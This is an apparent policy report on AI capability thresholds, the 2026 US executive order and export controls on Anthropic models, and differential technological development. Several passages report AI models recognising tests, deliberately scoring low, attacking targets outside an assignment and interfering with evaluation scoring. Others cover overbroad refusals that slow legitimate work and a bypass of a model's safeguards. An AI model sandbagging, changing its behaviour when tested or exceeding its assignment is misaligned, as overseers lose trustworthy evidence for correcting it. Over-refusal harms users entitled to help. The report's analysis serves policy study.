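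*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that such gaps can make a model look more capable than it is in practice or leave important behaviour untested. Laboratory studies with real people test the danger more realistically, but a regulator who waited for them might not have results until after the next model was released.

### Models that recognise a test

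All these tests assume that a model does its best and behaves as it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

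The researchers then calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. They also depend on which AI model produced the examples of real use, and on the models answering honestly, which nobody has verified. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity, so it does not rely on their answers, and finds that all six models studied distinguish tests from real use to some extent.

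Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

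OpenAI reports that in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, the nonprofit Apollo Research found signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour it had seen was not substantial evidence about the model either way. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment, but couldn't tell whether the model did so because it had noticed that the targets weren't real.

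The main worry with a capability threshold is that a model might deliberately score low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so unprompted, but a low score is now weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, especially if the model has some reason to avoid restrictions.

Models may interfere with tests in other ways. METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic also became less certain about its own models after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

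One remedy is to make tests look more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new ending. Another model, asked to pick the real record from each pair, chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases. The method is better for detecting everyday misbehaviour than rare abilities, because ordinary office work seldom calls for a cyberattack or a dangerous virus.

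Testers can also look for signs of deliberate failure. Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from partly trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this check relies on a model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning, and may stop working just when the danger becomes serious. Methods that examine or adjust a model's internal activity avoid this weakness. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers can't use such methods unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

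### Testing before the model is finished

Nobody can fully test a model until it exists, and by then its developer may already be using it. When OpenAI found it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it had to pause internal work that had begun before it knew which safeguards the model needed. A trigger tied to release would have taken effect even later and would not have addressed the risk of theft or an accident inside the company before then.

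OpenAI now restricts access to Astra models at first and requires them to pass certain tests before wider internal use as coding agents. These tests measure alignment, meaning whether a model follows its instructions and stays within its limits. They are useful, but before internal use begins, a regulator would also want to know how much damage the model could do.

Testing partly trained versions as well is probably the most practical way for developers to get an earlier answer. It takes time and money, and a half-trained model may do badly on tasks it will handle easily after more training. The interval between tests also matters. In the 20-step example, a developer that tested at 90 and then at 98 percent reliability per step would find the threshold already crossed, while one that also tested at 94 percent would see the success rate climb from 12 to 29 percent and could prepare.

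Forecasts could give still more warning. Zhao and Ren describe how developers fit a curve to smaller training runs and extend it to larger ones:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's prediction error after C operations of training, L∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants estimated from the smaller runs. A small error in α makes the forecast less accurate the further it extends. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable error by 11 percent, and a thousand times as much cuts it by 29 percent. If α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, those cuts could be 9 to 13 percent and 24 to 34 percent. A new training method can also change the curve.

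Regulators care about dangerous abilities, which are harder to forecast than prediction error. If a developer predicts that its next model will have a per-step reliability of 94 to 98 percent, the model's success rate on a 20-step attack could still be anywhere from 29 to 67 percent. Forecasts seem good enough to decide when to test and which safeguards to build in advance, but they cannot yet replace testing the finished model.

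### Who tests, and with what access

Developers have the best access to their models and the most to lose from a high score, which can delay a product or require expensive safeguards. Outside testers have less reason to want a low score, but they usually need the developer's permission and help. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. A longer test might not have changed Apollo's conclusion, but three days leaves little time to follow up a surprising result.

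Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities from testers. When Claude Fable 5's filters flagged a question, Anthropic's own apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Testers who used the API got a refusal instead, which they could count as a failure or resolve by letting the older model answer. Neither choice shows what Fable 5 itself could do with a dangerous question. SecureBio could test Astra more directly because OpenAI gave it a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

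Even a tester with good access has no power over the developer's decisions. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic showed it unpublished material, and METR still found the report's argument inadequate. That reflects well on both organisations, but the review was advisory, and METR couldn't require further tests or stronger safeguards.

A law could guarantee outsiders enough time, an unrestricted version of the model and the right to publish their findings. It could also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, for instance by licensing the evaluators, as the proposed US FRONTIER Act would. Governments can also run their own classified tests. But every additional copy of a dangerous model is another one to protect from theft, and few people have the skills to test one well.

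### When nobody can rule it out

The precautionary standard behind Anthropic's ASL-3 decision and OpenAI's response to Astra makes sense when a missed danger could be catastrophic and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden. It also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since with better evidence they may no longer have to apply the safeguards.

Taken literally, though, it is a standard no test could meet. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 26 percent. After 100 failures, that upper limit is still about 3 percent, and an attacker with a 3 percent chance per attempt would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A law would have to state how much doubt is acceptable and how many attempts to assume an attacker will make.

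False alarms also burden ordinary users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that Fable 5 sends users to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense and some tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. The safeguards could even make defenders less safe by keeping them from finding flaws that attackers can find with another company's model.

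These drawbacks are a good reason to make precautionary duties temporary and to set a date for reviewing the evidence. Further tests led OpenAI to confirm Astra's Critical rating within 25 days, so the early safeguards turned out to be justified. If the tests had contradicted the rating, OpenAI could have relaxed the safeguards.

Detecting a threshold becomes harder as tests saturate. Once every new model passes the available tests, developers can't use them to rule out the tested ability in any model, and the trigger no longer separates the models that need safeguards from those that don't. Anthropic's policy now puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can draw on evidence that no single test captures, but it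 leaves more to the company's judgement and is harder for a regulator to enforce.

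## What happened when the US government used capability as a trigger in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government twice acted on its own judgement of what AI models could do, instead of relying on their developers' judgement. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a secret test of models' hacking ability. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models that were already in use.

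### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold or revenue test. It considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

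The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying and cyber operations, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order doesn't explain why the NSA director was chosen, but NSA staff know which systems are hard to break into and can handle classified tests. The agency also has some reason to set the threshold low, since the order gives the government early access to covered models and the NSA wants to see more models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes the NSA's deputy director as wanting access to every model on the market. It adds that the NSA is reportedly testing versions of Anthropic's Mythos on the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

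A participating developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that officials help to choose. The public may have to wait longer. Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. That seems realistic if the government can test a model while its developer finishes its own checks.

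The order bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or approval, but it leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the president couldn't have mandated licensing or approval without a statute anyway. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to hold officials to the 30 days. Participation is only partly voluntary because, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out, a developer can't refuse the label even if it refuses to hand over its model.

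A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and that on 4 August officials discussed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

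The government still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public didn't know which models it covered. The government also doesn't appear to have announced that any model has met the threshold, but it has kept reviewing models. In September, White House officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites an official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model". Outsiders can't tell whether those models met the secret threshold or whether officials asked to see them regardless.

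### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in much the same way.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This applied both inside the United States and abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check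 its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep exports from reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

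Mayer Brown finds two weak points in the legal argument. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its parameters or source code. It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

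On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions of the release, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

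### How serious was the bypass?

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same, particularly military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

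There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a bypass that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. Officials who had just heard of a bypass couldn't know how many of the safeguards it removed, and waiting would have given attackers more time to find out.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that because no developer can make safeguards perfect, recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

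Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named eight of the models it had tested, and the government doesn't appear to have published any evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown didn't keep attackers from getting this technique's results, because they could have got the same help from models that stayed online. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

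Others suspected that politics played a part. Ten days before the letter, Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

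That refusal could equally explain why officials resorted to an order. They also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, although OpenAI was in no comparable dispute, which suggests a broader worry about hacking. And the shutdown cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, which looks more like haste than a plan to punish a company. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. If Commerce had been applying written criteria, outsiders could at least have checked whether Fable 5 met them.

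### Notice, appeals and equal treatment

Under the executive order, a developer can ask about a model before finishing it, so those who take part get some notice. Anthropic learned of the June letter's controls only when they took effect, although it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others.

A developer that disagrees with either kind of decision has little recourse. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that officials give written reasons, with secret details removed, and that developers be able to appeal to a different authority. Under the proposal, a developer could also release its model once the review period ran out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Anthropic had no such process and got its models back by negotiating. As part of the deal, it made promises about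 future models, which went well beyond fixing the flaw that Amazon had found.

The letter had the advantage of taking effect within hours, which would matter a great deal if a bypass really had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out the process. The proposed FRONTIER Act would provide for emergency orders. The June episode lacked an equally quick review. Anthropic began arguing on the first evening that other models could do the same things, but two weeks passed before anyone outside the government regained access.

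The government also treated similar companies differently:

| Model | What the government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Imposed export controls after release | Nobody could use it for 19 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls | Selected organisations regained access after 14 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners | General release about two weeks later |
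| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | No reported restriction |
| Open-weight models | Left them out of the voluntary framework | None |

Some of these differences may reflect real differences in danger, but nobody outside the government can check. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the process while his company complied with it.

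Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was a form of licensing. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a technology think tank, made this argument on the day OpenAI announced its limited release, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed after the framework was complete. "Licensing" overstates what the order itself does, but once Commerce had shown that it could shut down a leading model overnight, any developer had a strong reason to agree to a request.

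The exclusion of open-weight models is least suited to the danger, because nobody can add a filter like Fable 5's to copies that people have already downloaded. Foreign developers probably wouldn't send the NSA an unreleased model anyway, but the exclusion, as Defense One describes it, also covers American developers' open-weight models.

### What a published compute line would have changed

If the order had instead covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's earlier order, developers would have known before training that their models would be reviewed. Officials would also have had less room to favour one company over another.

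A compute threshold would have been worse at identifying the right models and would probably have missed capable open-weight ones such as Kimi K3. The NSA's benchmark can in principle identify such models, but the decision to exclude open-weight models removes that advantage.

A compute threshold would not have prevented the June shutdown either. The government already had early access to Fable 5 and had helped test its safeguards. It lacked an agreed way to judge a bypass found after release, and training compute does not help with that because it is the same whether the safeguards hold or fail.

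Anthropic has since proposed such a method, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The method would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A regulator could adopt the same criteria, but it should decide for itself which scores trigger action, because otherwise the companies would be deciding when the government may restrict their products.

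The government could publish a threshold based on something other than compute. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under an existing export category for new technologies. De Mooy would combine a public screen, based on compute or capability, with secret tests of the models it selects. Companies would still have to trust the government's interpretation of the secret results.

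### How much has to be secret?

The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that any government would want to keep this secret.

Secrecy also protects the test. If developers know the tasks, they can train for them, deliberately or by accident. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to score just below a known pass mark without making it much safer. A realistic test may also include unpatched flaws, which attackers could use if the NSA published them.

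These are good reasons to hide the tasks and perhaps the exact pass mark, but not to hide which kinds of ability count, how long a review lasts or how to appeal. De Mooy notes that under export rules for encryption, the government long published the key lengths that triggered controls while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The security argument is also weaker because the White House never classified the framework. An official said only that the lack of classification didn't oblige the White House to "broadcast" it to everyone.

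In September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, urged Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but argue that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes a law. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. This is less of a burden for them now because the framework excludes open-weight models, but they can't plan around an exemption whose terms they haven't read.

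Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory provide that check, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would use up some of a 30-day window, but it would provide a second opinion without revealing the test. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework.

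### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of following up. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, puts no agency in charge of compliance and sets no detailed standards for the auditors.

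Neither the accord nor its published follow-up sets a capability or compute threshold. The commitments apply to the six companies because they signed, regardless of what their models can do. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

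## Does the order in which AI capabilities arrive matter for safety?

The June executive order gives selected "trusted partners" early access to AI models with advanced hacking abilities. If defenders can use such a model before attackers have anything comparable, they may have time to fix the flaws it finds. The danger of a new ability therefore depends partly on which defences already exist.

### From nanotechnology to AI

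In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential. No ban is completely effective, and with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could kill everyone. But governments can affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

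Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He set out this "preferred order of arrival" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reasoning that a superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. The book also distinguishes "state risks", such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate while the world stays vulnerable, from "step risks", which come with a single transition.

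*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts rough numbers on this trade-off. It guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that each further year of safety research would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Waiting a year would add only about 0.0001 points of risk from natural disasters and 0.001 from nuclear war. On these figures, waiting is better unless other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, add more than a point of risk every year. The figures are little more than guesses, but they show that the same principle can favor hurrying or waiting, depending on which risks one considers largest.

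Even if a feasible technology is certain to be built eventually, Bostrom says it would still matter "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", as quoted in *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the concept of the same name. Some people object that somebody will eventually build any feasible technology, and Bostrom's book discusses a version of this claim, the "technological completion conjecture".

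In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) focus on the relative timing of technologies and name three kinds worth advancing early. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies protect people without modifying it. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. Sandberg also imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Vaccines could then have prevented the huge epidemics that followed in the Americas.

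Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a more optimistic version in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His approach, which supporters call defensive acceleration, is a broad research programme on defensive technologies that avoids centralised control. *Preparing for Launch* (2025), an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, builds on this approach. It argues that AI progress is path-dependent, so the order in which developers build capabilities may matter as much as which ones they build. Many abilities of general-purpose models serve both attack and defence. Progress is fastest where data is plentiful and experiments are quick, so a government that released useful data or funded a neglected field might change whether attackers or defenders get an ability first.

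Their examples include Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual. This is good evidence that a government can speed up a defence, but much weaker evidence that early choices set a technology on a lasting path. But the case for sequencing doesn't depend on a lasting path. If an attack becomes possible in March and the defence arrives in December, people are exposed for nine months, even if both were inevitable.

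### Order, gradualness and delay

Slowing AI down could improve safety in several ways that call for different policies. For example, someone concerned about the order in which technologies arrive wants good screening for dangerous DNA sequences to exist before a benchtop machine that prints DNA. Once the screening works, it makes little difference to them whether the machine arrives in two years or twenty.

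Gradual progress means that capabilities arrive in small steps. If the first machines can print only short sequences, people get a warning and some experience before machines can print longer ones. Delaying all capabilities gives people more time for every kind of preparation, including laws and norms that nobody has planned yet. Delay is less targeted than changing the order in which capabilities arrive, but it is also less fragile because it doesn't depend on picking the right defence in advance.

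Delay also means forgoing more of the benefits of new technology. Fist and colleagues criticise the original idea of differential development for neglecting these benefits. They list achievable medical technologies, such as better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A general delay can also leave the order unchanged if it holds up the defences for as long as the dangers.

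### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Toner calls the time between frontier models gaining an ability and widely available models gaining it an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment or prepare to make vaccines quickly. The buffer can begin before any model has the ability, if people can clearly see it coming.

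Suppose that an ability becomes widely available L months after it first appears at the frontier. A defence takes D months to put in place, and defenders start work A months before the ability appears. The period of exposure, in months, is then

exposure = max(0, D − A − L)

If D is 14 months, A is 3 months and L is 6 months, the buffer lasts 9 months but the defence takes 14, so people are exposed for 5 months.

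| Case | D | A | L | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Defenders start four months earlier | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Diffusion takes four months longer | 14 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| The defence takes four months less | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| The ability spreads in three months | 14 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

A month gained in any of these ways reduces exposure equally, but some ways are much easier than others. Starting earlier requires a forecast, which is why Toner supports more work on forecasting. If the forecast is wrong, defenders may waste money. Fist and colleagues warn that proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be hugely expensive today, though AI might suddenly make it affordable. They recommend preparing for this by tracking the models' progress and fixing slow government procurement.

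Slowing diffusion requires influence over other developers, including foreign ones. Toner supports limited efforts, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, but thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would fail. Speeding up defence seems the most dependable of the three, because it helps even if the forecast is wrong and rivals release their models early.

Gradual progress also tends to increase A, because a weak version of an ability gives warning of a strong one. Delaying the frontier by four months adds four months to A, as long as defenders keep working during the delay.

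The most important measure of L is the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can withdraw. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from general benchmarks that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. With the other numbers unchanged, a three-month lag means eight months of exposure, and a lag of six to seven months means four or five months.

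Raschka's figure measures the lag behind models that the public can already use. Defenders who get a model before its public release have more time than that, which is the main advantage of giving them access first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them without human help. It released the model only to participants in a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million in usage credits. Partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* quotes the company as saying that no developer yet had strong enough safeguards to release such models generally.

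By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The clearest success was at Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, shipped five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

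Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62.4 percent, which implies about 3,900 serious flaws. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that a serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

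The backlog then grew. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list, of which 217 were marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Some findings were of little use. About 1,650 were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

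The 217 fixes can't be the project's total, as Poireault (2026) presents them in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. The count is better evidence about open-source maintainers than about large companies that scan their own code. Results from a weaker Anthropic model support the same distinction. That model powers Claude Security, which companies use on their own software, and HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that users patched 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

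Finding a flaw is only the first part of D. Someone must also verify it, report it, write a patch and get people to install the patch. If finding flaws takes two of the 14 months in the example, a model that found them instantly would reduce exposure only from five months to three. Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support towards disclosing flaws, fixing them and deploying the patches.

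Similar ability spread quickly. By late May, within two months of the limited release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was publicly available and close to Mythos Preview on most of the exploit benchmarks that Anthropic cited. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and refuse requests. If the lag that Epoch AI reports applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up in October or November, around the time of VulnCheck's count. Attackers had also begun using AI without Mythos Preview. HotHardware mentions that Google had confirmed the first case of real attackers exploiting an unknown flaw with AI's help.

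In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's own earlier model. But GPT-5.5's scores support a milder version of his complaint, that defenders had a short lead over everyone else.

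The limited release probably helped large companies with security teams, and Mozilla's fixes protect Firefox users. It did far less for volunteers, who needed extra people more than bug reports. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That is reassuring so far, but nobody knows how many attacks the early access prevented.

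### Safety research before automated AI research

Differential development can also apply within AI research. Many researchers want AI safety methods to advance before AI systems can do most AI research on their own. Sandberg expects disaster if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to ensure its safety. Automated research makes the timing more urgent because it could make every later capability arrive sooner, while some defences, such as new laws and rebuilt power grids, would still take as long as before.

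By the time of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom had come to see safety as the part of AI with the clearest case for acceleration. He argued that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would be good overall, even if faster AI development were harmful in itself. If 100 people worked on safety and 10,000 on development, for example, the additions would double the safety workforce and enlarge the development workforce by only 1 percent. Safety research was still a small field in 2025, when Fist and colleagues put it at around 2 percent of AI papers.

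An adaptation buffer offers less protection against a model that escapes human control than against hackers. Hackers have to wait for an ability to spread, but such a model could do harm inside the company that built it, so L is zero. With D at 14 and A at 3, exposure lasts 11 months instead of five, and restricting the model's release doesn't shorten it. Toner limits her proposal to misuse because societies have long experience of adapting to people with dangerous tools, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

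However, it may not be possible for safety to come first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that safety research becomes more relevant as powerful AI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. Work done too early may not apply to the models that matter. An AI system that can do AI research can presumably also do some safety research, so the most useful safety tools might arrive at the same time as the danger they are meant to control.

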